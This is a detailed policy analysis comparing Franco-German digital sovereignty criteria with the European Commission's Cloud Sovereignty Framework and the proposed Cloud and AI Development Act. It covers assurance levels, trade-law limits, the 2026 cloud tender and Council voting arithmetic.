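The most important limit is the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Government Procurement, whose members include the EU, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan and South Korea. For contracts covered by the agreement, public buyers must treat suppliers from other members no worse than domestic ones. They may not treat a locally established company worse because it is foreign-owned, or take account of "offsets", which are conditions that encourage local development, such as requirements for domestic content or investment.

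Several of the economic indicators closely resemble offsets. If a German ministry awarded points for jobs in the EU, a losing bidder from Canada or South Korea could challenge the decision. The seat criterion under the first dimension similarly conflicts with the rule on foreign ownership.

The agreement applies only above certain contract values and only to the authorities and services that each member lists, so a buyer has to check whether it covers a particular cloud or AI service. Chinese companies cannot rely on the agreement because China is not a member. It also allows exceptions for national security and for measures necessary to protect public order or safety. Since France and Germany exclude national security from their joint paper, civilian buyers who use the paper's criteria would mostly need the exception for public order or safety.

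That exception is easier to invoke for requirements with a clear protective purpose. An authority can plausibly argue that the administrators of a population register must work in the EU, where its own courts can reach them, but it would struggle to show that requiring a sales office in Lyon makes the register safer. The governments may have had this distinction in mind, because they justify the indicators on European suppliers and research sites partly on the grounds that they reduce risks.

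A change in EU law would not remove the problem, because the EU cannot cancel its obligations to other countries by passing a regulation. EuroStack's *Reforming Public Procurement to Achieve Digital Sovereignty* (2025) notes that the Commission has promised to allow a preference for European products in public procurement for certain strategic sectors. The EU's obligations would limit both this preference and the points that CADA would give for value added in the Union.

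The agreement's procurement rules bind only public buyers, so private companies such as banks and carmakers can choose a European supplier for any reason, including to support jobs.

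## How the criteria compare with the Commission's own tests

The European Commission has two tests of its own for cloud services. One is a scoring system it has already used to buy services for the EU institutions. The other is Title IV of the CADA proposal, which would make graded requirements compulsory for public buyers throughout the EU. Both settle questions that France and Germany leave to the buyer, though the two tests sometimes settle them differently.

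### How the Cloud Sovereignty Framework works

The European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* (2025) dates from 20 October 2025 and accompanied a tender for cloud services. The Commission drew on Cigref's criteria for trusted clouds, the rules of Gaia-X, and French and German cloud strategies, among other sources. Evaluators assess each bid against eight objectives. For each one they decide on a Sovereignty Effectiveness Assurance Level (SEAL):

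- SEAL-0: Parties from outside the EU have exclusive control, and only foreign law governs the service.
- SEAL-1: EU law formally applies but is hard to enforce, and control is still exclusively foreign.
- SEAL-2: EU law is enforceable, but foreign parties have indirect control and important dependencies remain.
- SEAL-3: Foreign parties have only marginal control.
- SEAL-4: The EU has complete control over technology and operations, with no critical foreign dependency.

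Evaluators also calculate a score out of 100. The table combines the weights from the original framework with the main requirements from the European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework Implementation guidance*, which came after the tender.

| Objective | Weight | SEAL-2 requires | SEAL-3 requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | 15% | Service continues if the technology supplier cuts access, but without updates | Full guarantee of continued operation; access to the supplier's development plans |
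| Legal | 10% | Separate legal entities; limited exposure to export controls | No foreign law can apply |
| Data and AI | 10% | Customer controls encryption, location and deletion | AI designed in the EU |
| Operational | 15% | Local operation, with some foreign expertise; documented alternatives | Expertise available in Europe |
| Supply chain | 20% | Most of the chain documented; critical suppliers open to audit | Most services designed in the EU |
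| Technology | 15% | Partly interoperable services | Mostly open source, with mainly European contributors |
| Security | 10% | Basic security grade; local operation; audits allowed | Higher security grade |
| Environment | 5% | Documented approach | Nothing further |

The level takes priority over the score. A bid's overall SEAL is the lowest it reaches on any objective, so a bid with SEAL-3 on seven objectives and SEAL-1 on the eighth counts as SEAL-1. The Commission set SEAL-2 as the minimum for its tender. It compared scores only for bids that reached that minimum, and the scores formed part of the mark for quality.

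To calculate the score, evaluators divide a bid's points on each objective by the maximum, multiply the result by the weight, and add up the eight results. A bid with 30 out of 40 points for its supply chain gets 15 of the 20 points that objective can add to the score. A bid with no points on the legal objective and full marks on the others would score 90. The minimum level therefore has to guard against exposure to foreign law. The Commission justified the legal objective's low weight by pointing to other legal safeguards in the tender.

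The guidance mentions 43 questions, but the European Commission's *Sovereign Cloud Framework explained* (2026) counts 48 criteria without explaining the difference. Evaluators ask 19 of the 43 questions separately for every technical layer, such as storage or networking, which makes it harder to overlook one foreign component deep inside a service.

### The first tender

The Commission announced the winners on 17 April 2026. Marchandon (2026), writing for Reuters, put the value at 180 million euros over six years. According to *Commission advances cloud sovereignty through strategic procurement* (European Commission, 2026), the Commission made four awards so that the institutions would not depend on a single provider. The German company STACKIT and the French company Scaleway won on their own. Luxembourg's Post Telecom won with OVHcloud and CleverCloud, and Belgium's Proximus won with a group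 that uses services from Mistral, Clarence and S3NS, the French operator of Google's cloud technology.

The Next Web's *EU awards its €180 million sovereign cloud contract to four European providers* (2026) took the Proximus award as a sign that non-European technology can count as sovereign if its governance is strict enough. The requirements support that reading. SEAL-2 expressly allows a service that would keep running but lose its updates if the supplier cut access. The head of the French cybersecurity agency described S3NS's position in the same way. *European Commission Advances Digital Sovereignty with New Cloud Contracts* (Kiara, 2026) reported that most of the winners reached SEAL-3, which suggests that at least one did not.

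In its guidance, the Commission admits two weaknesses. The first is that SEAL-4, the top level, is of little use today because European providers depend on foreign chips and other hardware. The Commission suggests relaxing it, at least temporarily, so that it can distinguish between providers, for example by how exposed they are to a hostile takeover. The second is that the method relies on bidders' descriptions of themselves, which took evaluators a great deal of work to check. A small town that wanted to copy the method would have far fewer people to do this checking.

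### What CADA would require of a provider

CADA would replace the score with four Union assurance levels. The criteria are in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). They cover software but exclude hardware. A provider has to meet every criterion for its level, and failing a requirement of a lower level also rules out the higher ones. The first three levels compare as follows:

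| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Provider, infrastructure and customer data in the EU | Also subcontractors and staff | As level 2 |
| Foreign control | Allowed, with one condition on the home country's laws | Allowed if the provider prevents foreign access, disruption and enforcement of foreign sanctions | Excluded, unless the Commission has recognised the country |
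| Staff and support | Support from outside the EU allowed with safeguards | Support only from within the EU; buyer may require EU citizens | Staff must be EU citizens |
| Certification | State-of-the-art security, no certificate | European certificate of at least "substantial" level | As level 2 |
| Software | No SBOM | Complete SBOM; source code audits of security-relevant foreign components; migration plan | SBOM and controls on foreign software |
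| First check | Provider assesses itself | Independent auditor | Independent auditor |

The level 1 condition on foreign control is that the provider's home country must not require it to report software flaws to the authorities before anyone is known to have exploited them. Public buyers can require exceptions to the rules on where data must stay.

Level 4 is for the most sensitive uses. Simmons & Simmons' *Outline on the proposal for the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* summarises its requirements as stricter cybersecurity, no foreign control, and effective control over critical software components and supply chains.

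The European certificate for levels 2 and 3 does not exist yet. Until it does, national certificates apply where a country has them, and elsewhere a provider must show that it meets the highest standards in EU law. The same level could therefore require a long examination in France and a lighter one in a country without its own scheme.

Under the Commission's CADA proposal, level 1 providers publish their own statement of conformity. A national authority reviews it, except that statements by small and medium-sized providers are valid immediately. From level 2, the provider chooses and pays an auditor, whose fee may not depend on the result. The authority in the provider's home country then has 60 days to assess the evidence, and authorities in other countries have another 60 days to object. If they cannot agree, the Commission decides. A public register lists the recognised services, so a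 town would not have to investigate a provider's ownership itself. This is a large practical advantage over the Franco-German criteria, under which every buyer has to do its own research.

### Which purchases need which level

Each member state would have to assess the risk within a year of the law's entry into force and every two years after that. It would identify the public-sector activities that use cloud services and help preserve public order, and assign each one level 2, 3 or 4 after considering how sensitive the data is and how much harm foreign access or an interruption could do. The Commission would supply the method and could impose a different level if it found a member state's choice inadequate.

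An authority that needs a new provider as a result would have at most 12 months to move. Schleswig-Holstein took about half a year to move its email alone, so 12 months would be tight for a move that involves many specialist applications.

All other public-sector activities would need level 1. The procurement rules apply to authorities that buy cloud services for their exclusive use, and include three exceptions. An authority may buy an unrecognised service if no recognised one is suitable, if a similar tender in the past year attracted no suitable bids, or if compliance would be disproportionately expensive. The proposal does not define "disproportionate", and this exception could become the most widely used.

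Companies in critical sectors such as energy or banking could carry out similar assessments voluntarily. The Commission could later make the assessments compulsory in particular cases, whereas France and Germany rule out any conditions on private purchasing.

### Which foreign countries could qualify

At level 3, the Commission could admit providers under the control of a third country that meets six conditions:

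1. The Commission has formally approved its protection of personal data.
2. It has no measures that would give it access to non-personal data in conflict with the EU's Data Act.
3. It cannot force a provider to interrupt or degrade a service, or to apply sanctions that are not legitimate under EU or national law.
4. It does not prevent the provider from supplying state-of-the-art technology.
5. Its market is open to European cloud services.
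6. It gives European cloud services equivalent access to its public contracts.

To count as sovereign, a provider from a recognised country would still have to pass the level 3 audit and show that it prevents foreign access and disruption. The Commission would publish a list of recognised countries and could withdraw a country's status. The Franco-German rule on trusted partner states provides for neither.

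The Franco-German criteria also differ from CADA's in that they mainly concern values, such as democracy and human rights. CADA's second and third conditions concern what a foreign government can legally do, and its last two concern trade. A well-governed democracy could therefore fail CADA's conditions because it reserves some contracts for its own companies, even if its laws pose no danger to European data.

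The United States would find it very hard to meet these conditions. It has an approval for personal data, but the Commission would have to consider whether that approval covers the whole country or only certified companies. American sanctions law appears to conflict directly with the third condition, and the CLOUD Act probably conflicts with the second. Recognition would therefore require either a change in American law or a very generous reading of the European law.

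### Open source and European value

Article 41 has "open source first" in its heading, but it only obliges the EU and member states to encourage public bodies to use open standards and open source components, taking into account functions, security and total cost. An authority could still buy a closed product if it finds it cheaper or more capable.

Jones Day's *European Commission’s Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* (2026) calls the principle a structural challenge to companies that sell proprietary software. A strict priority rule would be such a challenge, but encouragement alone is unlikely to change their business much. In practice, the article is close to the Franco-German statement that open source "can and should" play an important role.

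CADA is more specific about European industry. Public bodies buying innovative cloud services or AI systems would have to consider "Union added value" as part of a bid's quality. According to Eubelius' *The Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*, this would apply to contracts of any value. Bidders could earn points by using EU software or hardware, integrating technology from European research, or making supply more secure.

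The proposal suggests capping this criterion at 15 of 120 points (12.5%) and says that it must not be decisive. The cap keeps a much worse bid from winning on added value, but the criterion can still decide a close contest. Suppose a European bid gets 80 of the other 105 points and 14 for added value, while a foreign bid gets 88 and 2. The European bid wins by 94 to 90, despite being eight points behind on everything else.

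The corresponding Franco-German dimension has no maximum weight, so a buyer could give economic value at least as much weight as protection from foreign law. That would be much harder to defend under the EU's trade commitments.

### The three systems side by side

| | Joint paper | Cloud Sovereignty Framework | CADA proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership test | Headquarters of the top-holding company | Where decisive authority lies; risk of a change of control | Foreign control, with safeguards at level 2 and a general ban from level 3 |
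| Foreign partners | Trusted partner states, without a list | No separate category | Six conditions and a public list, for level 3 only |
| Data | Asks the Commission to define standards | Customer controls encryption, location and deletion from SEAL-2 | Customer data stays in the EU unless the buyer requires otherwise |
| Switching | Reasonable time and cost, without figures | Documented alternatives from SEAL-2 | Migration plan for foreign software from level 2 |
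| Economic contribution | Indicators without a formula | Part of the strategic objective | Suggested maximum of 15 out of 120 points |
| Scope | All digital technology, except defence and national security | Cloud services in tenders that use it | Mainly cloud services for public bodies, including defence |
| Offsetting | Allowed, depending on the context | Only above the minimum level | Not allowed within a level |
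| Legal force | None | Binding on bidders in a tender that uses it | Binding throughout the EU if adopted |

A company is usually controlled from the country where it has its seat, but not always. Suppose an American company owns 40% of a French provider and can veto its budget and choose its chief executive. The provider may still be at the top of the ownership chain, so it could meet the Franco-German criterion. CADA uses the definition of control in the European Defence Fund regulation, which refers to direct or indirect decisive influence. The American company's rights might well amount to such influence, and the provider would then fail at level 3.

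Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026) describes level 3 as requiring ownership and control in the EU. The annex mentions only control, so having widely scattered American shareholders would not disqualify a company. Neither CADA nor the joint paper clearly covers an American individual who owns a French company directly, because CADA refers to third countries and legal entities established there.

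CADA also deals better with European companies that do business abroad. From level 2, a provider with a subsidiary in a third country has to separate it legally, technically and organisationally from the European parent. OVHcloud has this kind of exposure, which the seat criterion does not address.

The difference in scope is larger than the table shows. France and Germany want to assess chips, networks, AI models and office software installed on a town's own computers, as well as cloud services. CADA treats remote access to an AI system as a cloud service, but it excludes the system and the underlying model. If a public body used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on Mistral's European servers, the assurance level would cover Mistral's hosting but not the model's origin.

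CADA includes defence and national security among the activities that governments must assess. In the text BMDS published, France and Germany exclude both areas and describe them as the sole responsibility of the member states. Changing the criteria would not resolve this disagreement, because it is about who may decide.

Unlike the joint paper, CADA does not define digital sovereignty. The bill reportedly uses the word "sovereignty" 72 times, but the list of definitions in Article 2 omits it. This matters little for audits, because Article 2 does define "control", "software" and "component", which are the terms an auditor needs. The Franco-German definition explains the policy's purpose but would not help an auditor decide whether a provider passes. The gap would become a problem mainly when the Commission updates the criteria, because the law would contain no agreed aim against which to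 judge the changes. The Commission would have to review the criteria at least every 18 months.

### An American-owned provider under each test

Provider B in the invented example has an American parent and data centres in the EU. This comparison assumes that its staff and all customer data are in the EU too. The outcome depends partly on how closely the parent is involved, so the table distinguishes an ordinary subsidiary from one that has its own management, keeps its systems separate and gives customers their own encryption keys.

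| Test | Ordinary subsidiary | Separated subsidiary |
|---|---|---|
| Joint paper | Fails the seat criterion unless the United States is a trusted partner, but can make up for it | Same, with better marks for limiting foreign access |
| Commission tender with SEAL-2 minimum | Probably rejected | Possibly admitted |
| CADA level 1 | Passes | Passes |
| CADA level 2 | Probably fails | Depends on the audit |
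| CADA level 3 | Fails unless the United States is recognised | Same |
| CADA level 4 | Fails | Fails |

The two approaches have similar practical results for a town's events calendar. CADA would admit B after a self-assessment, and a buyer following the Franco-German logic would give little weight to foreign law because the case is harmless.

The joint paper and CADA give different results for a register of residents. If the government assigned the register level 3 under CADA, provider B would be excluded, however good its infrastructure. Provider A, which is European-owned and runs licensed American software, could still qualify if it passed the audit. Under the joint paper's criteria, weighted equally, B scores higher than A. An authority could therefore choose B in good faith under the Franco-German criteria and break the law under CADA.

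Under the Commission's scoring system, the result depends almost entirely on the minimum. Suppose the separated version of B reaches SEAL-2 and earns 60% of the points on every objective except the legal one, where it earns 20%. It scores 56, while a European competitor with 60% on every objective scores 60. B could close the gap by raising its supply chain result from 60% to 80%. So once a bidder meets the minimum, the Commission's system lets it offset weak results with strong ones almost as much as the joint paper does.

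Level 2 of CADA is the hardest case to predict. Read literally, the annex requires a provider to prevent foreign access and disruption altogether. A subsidiary can hardly guarantee that if its foreign parent can replace its managers. Encryption would solve only part of the problem.

The Commission states in a recital that the special European versions offered by foreign providers "do not address the core sovereignty issues". But the criteria for level 2 would let such a provider try to prove otherwise to an auditor it chooses. Level 2 will protect against little more than carelessness if auditors accept contracts and organisational charts as proof, but few American-owned services will pass if auditors insist on technical proof that the parent company cannot intervene.

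The Commission's two tests can also give different results. A would struggle to reach SEAL-3, which requires that most services originate in the EU and most software is open source. CADA's level 3 allows licensed American software if the provider controls and documents it. A could therefore hold the third of four levels under CADA but only a middling level in the Commission's tender.

### Would CADA preserve the status quo?

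The most detailed criticism of Title IV comes from Open Future, a European policy organisation. In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, published on 3 November, Zuzanna Warso and Kristina Irion (2026) argue that the Commission presents dependence on foreign providers as a question of sovereignty but treats it as an information-security risk. They conclude that CADA is more likely to preserve the status quo than to help build an open source European alternative.

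A security assessment identifies what could go wrong in each activity and adds safeguards where the danger is serious. It can miss a dependence that builds up across many harmless activities. One town's calendar on an American cloud does not threaten public order. But if thousands of towns use the same provider for calendars, forms and websites, that provider can raise prices for all of them, and European competitors lose the customers they would need to grow.

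Warso and Irion estimate that about 70% of public-sector activities fall under level 1. A foreign provider with a European subsidiary and European data centres can meet that level without changing its ownership. They also fear that the levels could become maximum requirements, and the proposal's wording partly supports this concern. The Commission's explanation of the proposal calls level 1 a minimum requirement, but the article itself says only that the public bodies concerned "shall use" services with level 1. If a town required level 2 for its website, a losing bidder could complain that the town had no right to ask for more than level 1.

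They recommend removing public order as the condition for higher levels, or at least defining it broadly. Removing it would make it harder for the EU to defend excluding foreign suppliers from contracts covered by the World Trade Organization's procurement agreement, because the Commission relies on the agreement's public order exception to justify those exclusions. A broad definition would carry less risk, provided governments could still explain why an activity falls within it.

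The Commission's best defence is that its approach is proportionate, since most public services do not handle secrets. The Commission also expects public requirements to influence regulated private companies over time. But that influence would be small if most public contracts only require what the large American providers already offer.

The Franco-German criteria would address part of the criticism. They have no public-order threshold, and the substitutability dimension is useful even for an events calendar, because lock-in costs money whether or not the data is sensitive. The paper's proactive side also goes beyond security. The seat criterion would count against the American "sovereign cloud" offers that Warso and Irion expect at level 2.

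But France and Germany also start from the risk of each use, so a buyer following their approach could treat thousands of harmless purchases separately and overlook their combined effect. Offsetting would also let a town renew its contract with an American provider it likes. For the 70% of activities at level 1, this would preserve the status quo as reliably as CADA would.

On some points CADA is stronger than the joint paper. Warso and Irion worry that the Commission could recognise a third country after the law is in force, and they want a public consultation and a published assessment of every condition. The joint paper sets no conditions precise enough to assess. They also object that CADA's ban on using service-generated data to train foreign AI systems does not clearly extend to all customer data, and that it does not expressly restrict what a provider does with such data inside the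 EU. The joint paper has no rule on AI training, and it does not provide for the independent board of national authorities that Warso and Irion would prefer to the Commission as the final arbiter.

They also want "open source first" to become a real rule and multi-vendor strategies to become the default. Under CADA, governments are only asked to consider using several vendors. The joint paper lists such strategies only as characteristics that a replaceable system "could include", so adopting its wording would change little on either point.

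The joint paper could add most on hardware. Warso and Irion criticise the assurance levels for excluding it, since software and hardware dependencies are closely connected. France and Germany include hardware in their definition and ask for diversified supply chains. A strict hardware requirement would exclude every provider today, as the Commission learned with SEAL-4. It would be realistic to require providers to disclose where critical chips and servers come from and how long the service could run without new ones. This would give buyers information that they can't get from an assurance level or a company's address.

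## How the criteria could enter EU law

To make cloud providers disclose where their critical chips come from, the EU would have to add that requirement to CADA while the draft is still under negotiation. The Council of the EU, made up of ministers from the 27 member states, and the European Parliament, with 720 elected members, must both approve the same text. The Commission, which proposes EU laws, can settle details later if the law gives it that power.

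An authority can already use some of the criteria in its own purchases, but only EU legislation would bind public buyers everywhere. France and Germany have four routes:

| Route | Who decides | What France and Germany can do | What fits from the joint paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amending CADA | Council and Parliament | Suggest wording and vote in the Council; try to persuade members of the Parliament | Definition, ownership test, conditions for partner states, disclosure of hardware |
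| Commission acts once CADA is in force | Commission, supervised by the member states or by both institutions | Vote on a draft act or gather a majority against it | Recognition of partner states, updated criteria |
| Revising procurement law | Council and Parliament | The same as for CADA, but largely through other ministers | Economic value, open source, exit plans |
| Standards for the most sensitive data | Commission if a law already empowers it, otherwise Council and Parliament | Ask the Commission for a proposal | The request under the fourth dimension |

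### Possible amendments to CADA

The easiest amendment would add a definition of digital sovereignty, which the proposal lacks. The definition would impose no duty on providers but would give the Commission an aim when it reviews the criteria. The Franco-German wording would first need to be narrowed, because it covers hardware and private organisations, which are largely outside CADA. Its call for competitive technology could also help a rejected foreign provider challenge the rejection in court. If other governments objected, the definition could go into a recital, an introductory paragraph that helps courts interpret a law but creates no obligations.

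The ownership test is harder to fit into EU law. Replacing CADA's test of foreign control with the seat criterion would weaken level 3, because a company with its head office in France could qualify even if an American shareholder chose its chief executive. The seat criterion would have more effect if added to level 2, where CADA accepts foreign-controlled providers that can prevent interference. American-owned services would then be confined to level 1, unless the United States counted as a trusted partner. American providers would probably lose more business from this amendment than from any other.

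France and Germany could also add democracy, human rights and the rule of law to CADA's six conditions for third countries. Few governments would oppose this openly. It would change little for the United States, whose laws on data access and sanctions are already the main obstacle. In practice, it would give the Commission a reason to remove a country from the list if its democracy collapsed.

A fourth amendment could reserve the faster permits that CADA would introduce for data centres for the "sovereign data centres" that France and Germany call for. As Ströbele Romero (2026) points out in *Die EU sucht die digitale Souveränität*, CADA does not restrict who may build data centres. Critics such as the European Pirate Party therefore expect it to strengthen the large American companies. France and Germany could propose the amendment, though they would first have to define "sovereign data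 centres". They may not want to restrict the permits, because they have also promised to remain an attractive destination for investment in digital technology.

The offsetting rule does not fit into CADA, which requires a provider to meet every criterion for its level. If the two governments added the rule, the system of levels would no longer work.

Any government can suggest wording when national officials go through the proposal in the Council's working party. In the Parliament, only members can propose amendments. Germany and France elect 177 of the 720 members, about a quarter, but these members belong to competing political groups and take no instructions from their governments. Negotiators from both institutions then work out a compromise with the Commission. The Commission's support helps because the Council must normally be unanimous to adopt an amendment that the Commission rejects.

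### What a majority in the Council needs

The Council adopts a law like CADA by qualified majority. Under the EU treaties, at least 55% of the member states (15 of 27), representing at least 65% of the EU's population, have to vote in favour. An abstention has the same effect as a vote against.

Any 13 countries can block a text, because only 14 are then left to vote in favour. A smaller group can also block it if it includes at least four countries and represents more than 35% of the EU's population.

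Votes in 2026 use population figures for 1 January 2025. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, put the population at 450.4 million for the EU, 83.6 million for Germany and 68.6 million for France. Germany has 18.6% of the EU's population and France 15.2%, or 33.8% together. They need 13 more countries with a combined population of about 141 million to adopt a text, and at least two other countries with a combined population of about 5.5 million to block one.

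| Countries voting together | Number | Share of population | Can they adopt a text? | Can they block one? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France and Germany | 2 | 33.8% | No | No |
| France, Germany and Italy | 3 | 46.9% | No | No, a fourth country is missing |
| France, Germany, Belgium and Luxembourg | 4 | 36.6% | No | Yes |
| The five largest (with Italy, Spain and Poland) | 5 | 65.9% | No, ten more countries are missing | Yes |
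| All except France and Germany | 25 | 66.2% | Yes | Yes |

France and Germany can therefore block a text quite easily, since almost any two partners will do, but getting their own wording adopted is much harder. The newer population figures that will apply in 2027 are unlikely to change this, because the two countries' combined share would have to rise by more than a percentage point to pass 35%.

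Past disputes show which governments might vote against the criteria. In 2022, member states were arguing over whether the planned European cloud certificate should require immunity from foreign law. Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Greece, Ireland, Latvia, Lithuania, the Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia and Sweden submitted a joint paper that year, *Perspective on cloud certification and data sovereignty under the Cybersecurity Act* (Council of the EU, 2022).

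If the same eleven countries opposed a seat criterion at level 2, they could not block it alone, because they represent 23.1% of the population. With Germany, they would represent 41.7% and could block it. Without Germany, they would need Italy or any two other countries. A Franco-German agreement is therefore valuable to France mainly because it keeps Germany from joining them.

### What other governments want

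Governments were still divided in the autumn before the joint paper. Euractiv's *EU countries split over extraterritorial in cloud sovereignty definition* (2025) reported in October 2025 that France wanted a Council text to address American laws on data access, while several smaller countries opposed this. In its conclusions that December, the Council of the EU (2025) called for measures to strengthen digital sovereignty that are "coherent, effective and bold, yet risk-based and open". Both camps could accept that wording, so it does little to settle their dispute.

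Telecoms ministers discussed the Commission's package on 9 June 2026, six days after its publication. Most of the positions known so far come from that meeting, which Agence Europe's *EU Member States say Tech Sovereignty Package is "moving in the right direction"* describes:

- Poland's deputy minister, Dariusz Standerski, wanted all countries to apply the same standards and to carry out assessments uniformly.
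- Sweden's minister, Erik Slottner, did not want to break off relations with the United States. What mattered to him was that European data "are processed in Europe or under European law". His answer to the "kill switch" was better data portability, so that customers can leave.
- Spain's minister, Óscar López, wanted a balance between market freedom and stronger sovereignty.
- Cyprus's deputy minister, Nicodemos Damianou, said that openness to the world did not rule out developing Europe's own capacities.

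Poland's demand is the hardest to reconcile with the joint paper, which allows two authorities to correctly reach opposite results for the same service. Sweden's position is close to the substitutability dimension but further from the seat criterion. An American provider could process data in Europe and make it easy to take away while keeping its head office in Seattle. The condition "or under European law" is also looser than it sounds, because American law can apply to the same data.

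The Dutch position shows that the division of 2022 does not reliably show where governments stand now. The Netherlands and Denmark were both among the eleven, but before the Commission published its package, the Netherlands asked for CADA to include a common, layered definition of a "sovereign cloud", partly to prevent sovereignty washing. It also supported earlier position papers from Germany and Denmark. A layered definition is closer to the Commission's four levels than to the Franco-German text, which has no grades, so the Dutch government may feel it already has much of what it asked for.

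All these governments stated their views before 17 June, so they were responding to the Commission and not to the joint paper. No other member state is known to have formally endorsed the paper since then, although Wildberger wanted as many as possible to do so.

### Are France and Germany still aligned?

At the June meeting, Wildberger called the two countries "perfectly aligned" on technological sovereignty, but their ministers stressed different things. Le Hénanff wanted to go further than the Commission, with public procurement incentives to guarantee a European preference and a common fund for "European champions". Wildberger wanted CADA not to "add an additional layer of bureaucracy", and said that "market shares are won; they cannot simply be decreed".

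Wildberger supported this by citing two of Germany's largest cloud contracts, which had gone to European bidders: a consortium of SAP and Deutsche Telekom, and Schwarz Digits, the digital arm of the Schwarz retail group. He said they won because they were the most competitive on all criteria. If so, a preference would not have changed who won those contracts, but France's argument is about the contracts that European bidders would lose without one.

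The two cabinets met on 17 July in Augustusburg, near Chemnitz, and promised to work together in the EU negotiations. The Franco-German Ministerial Council described their common aim as a Europe that can act more independently while keeping its markets open, staying innovative and competitive, and working with partners it trusts. The passage on digital sovereignty does not include Le Hénanff's guaranteed preference or common fund.

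The promise is also vaguer than others from the same day. On quantum technology, the two governments signed a paper with common positions on a planned EU law. On the car industry, they wanted to develop a joint approach by the end of the summer. For CADA, they set no deadline and named no article they wanted to change. They also agreed in general terms to strictly limit new bureaucratic burdens in EU legislation, which is closer to Wildberger's concern than to Le Hénanff's.

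There has been no public sign since July of a break or a joint amendment. In the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *Mit mehr Abhängigkeit digital souverän werden?* (2026), the German digital rights campaigner Markus Beckedahl accuses the federal government of seeking independence through more dependence. He writes that it courted Amazon and Nvidia at an investors' summit in the belief that Germany would be safe if American companies built enough data centres there. He also criticises plans for the German intelligence services to handle secrets with Google's cloud software.

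Both examples are compatible with the joint paper, which excludes national security and does not prohibit foreign investment. But a government that wants more American data centres has less reason to fight for a strict ownership test. The plan for the intelligence services also gives Germany a reason to keep national security out of CADA, as France also wants.

### Where CADA stands in December 2026

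Six months after the proposal, the Council and the Parliament are both at an early stage. In early November, each was still working on its position, according to Ströbele Romero.

Ireland chairs the Council until the end of December. It planned a progress report on CADA; such a report records where the talks stand and doesn't bind any government. Telecoms ministers met in Brussels on 1 December (Cyprus News Agency's *Στο Συμβούλιο Τηλεπικοινωνιών ΕΕ η Κύπρος* (2026)). Lithuania takes over in January 2027 and will probably lead the search for a common position. The country in the chair drafts the compromise texts, and Lithuania was one of the eleven signatories in 2022.

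On 22 January 2026, before the Commission made its proposal, the Parliament adopted a resolution on technological sovereignty. Its Committee on Industry, Research and Energy prepared the text, with the French far-right member Sarah Knafo as rapporteur, the member who drafts a text and steers it through the votes. The European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on European technological sovereignty* (2026) calls the resolution a "strong call" for action against dependence on foreign providers, but the resolution has no legal force. The same committee had commissioned a study that puts European providers' share of the EU cloud market at 13%, below Synergy's estimate of 15%.

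On 11 November, Euronews' *EU lawmakers push to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign cloud providers* (2026) reported that lawmakers wanted CADA to give Europe more control over essential technologies and to help its technology industry grow and compete globally. On 24 November, heise online's *Cloud- und KI-Gesetz* (2026) reported that the rapporteurs' draft was out, some days later than expected.

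Connect Europe, an association of large telecoms companies, welcomed the direction of the draft but urged caution over a proposal to extend mandatory sovereignty requirements to private critical operators (Telecompaper's *Connect Europe urges caution over EU CADA plans to apply sovereignty requirements*). The Commission had proposed mainly voluntary assessments for these companies.

On this point, the Parliament could go well beyond the joint paper, in which France and Germany rule out any conditions on what companies buy from one another. If the committee keeps the extension, the two governments will have to oppose it in the negotiations or give up this limit. Accepting the extension would at least apply the law to some of the company spending in the Asterès study.

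No draft or amendment is yet known to use the joint paper's wording. Announcements of the rapporteurs' draft do not mention the paper, but this is weak evidence, because a draft can borrow wording without citing the source, and other members can still propose amendments. The committee and then the full Parliament must approve a position before talks with the Council can begin.

### Rules the Commission would write later

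Even a finished CADA would leave the Commission much to decide, including which foreign countries to recognise and how to update the criteria. EU law has two main types of act for such decisions, and the choice between them would matter greatly to France and Germany.

The Commission can use a delegated act to amend or supplement less important parts of a law. The Parliament can object only with a majority of all its members, currently 361. The Council can object only if at least 20 of the 27 countries, with 65% of the population, vote to do so. This majority is larger than usual because the Council would not be voting on a Commission proposal. If the Commission recognised the United States through a delegated act, France and Germany would need 18 other governments, or the Parliament, to stop it.

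Before adopting an implementing act, the Commission usually has to consult a committee of officials from the member states, who vote by the Council's rules. A qualified majority against the draft stops it. If there is no qualified majority either way, the Commission can generally go ahead unless a simple majority of the committee's members, which is 14, opposes the draft.

The legislators can reverse this default by stating in the law that the Commission may not act without the committee's approval. France and Germany would then need only two suitable partners to block a recognition they considered dangerous. For governments that left "trusted partner" undefined, such a clause could be more useful than another condition on the list, because it would let them judge each country when the question arises. But any other blocking minority could also keep out a country that France and Germany wanted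 to admit.

### Procurement law

CADA mainly concerns cloud services. The general procurement rules, which the EU is also revising, matter more for office software, networks and other technology. Ministers for the internal market and industry debated a public procurement act on 3 December 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Competitiveness Council (Internal market and industry)* (2026).

Several criteria would fit better in a general procurement law than in CADA. Such a law could require exit plans for every large software purchase, or require authorities to explain why they chose a closed product over an open one. It could also cap the weight given to economic value, which the joint paper does not do. EU obligations under the World Trade Organization's procurement agreement would still limit any preference for European bidders.

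The majority rule is the same as for CADA, but most of the ministers and officials involved are different. The French economy ministry's department for business policy helped write the joint paper, but Germany's economy ministry, which is responsible for procurement law, did not. The BMDS would therefore have to persuade that ministry before it could speak for Germany in this negotiation.

### Standards for the most sensitive data

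The Commission could answer the Franco-German request for protection standards with a recommendation at any time, but recommendations are not binding. To make privacy-enhancing technologies mandatory, the Commission needs a law that gives it that power.

CADA could be that law if the Council and the Parliament wrote the power into it, for example by letting the Commission specify encryption or confidential computing for level 4. The European cloud certificate is another possibility, but member states have already failed once to agree on including immunity from foreign law in it.

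A separate law would take longest. Only the Commission could propose it, though the Council can request a proposal by a simple majority of 14 countries. France and Germany would therefore need the support of 12 other countries to make a request, and the Commission could still refuse as long as it gave its reasons.

Whichever legal route they choose, France and Germany first have to settle their own disagreement. In negotiations over an EU standard, a French official would probably start from the pass-or-fail approach of SecNumCloud, and a German official from several levels of control. The joint paper contains no text that either could cite in support of their position.

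### Did the paper come two weeks too late?

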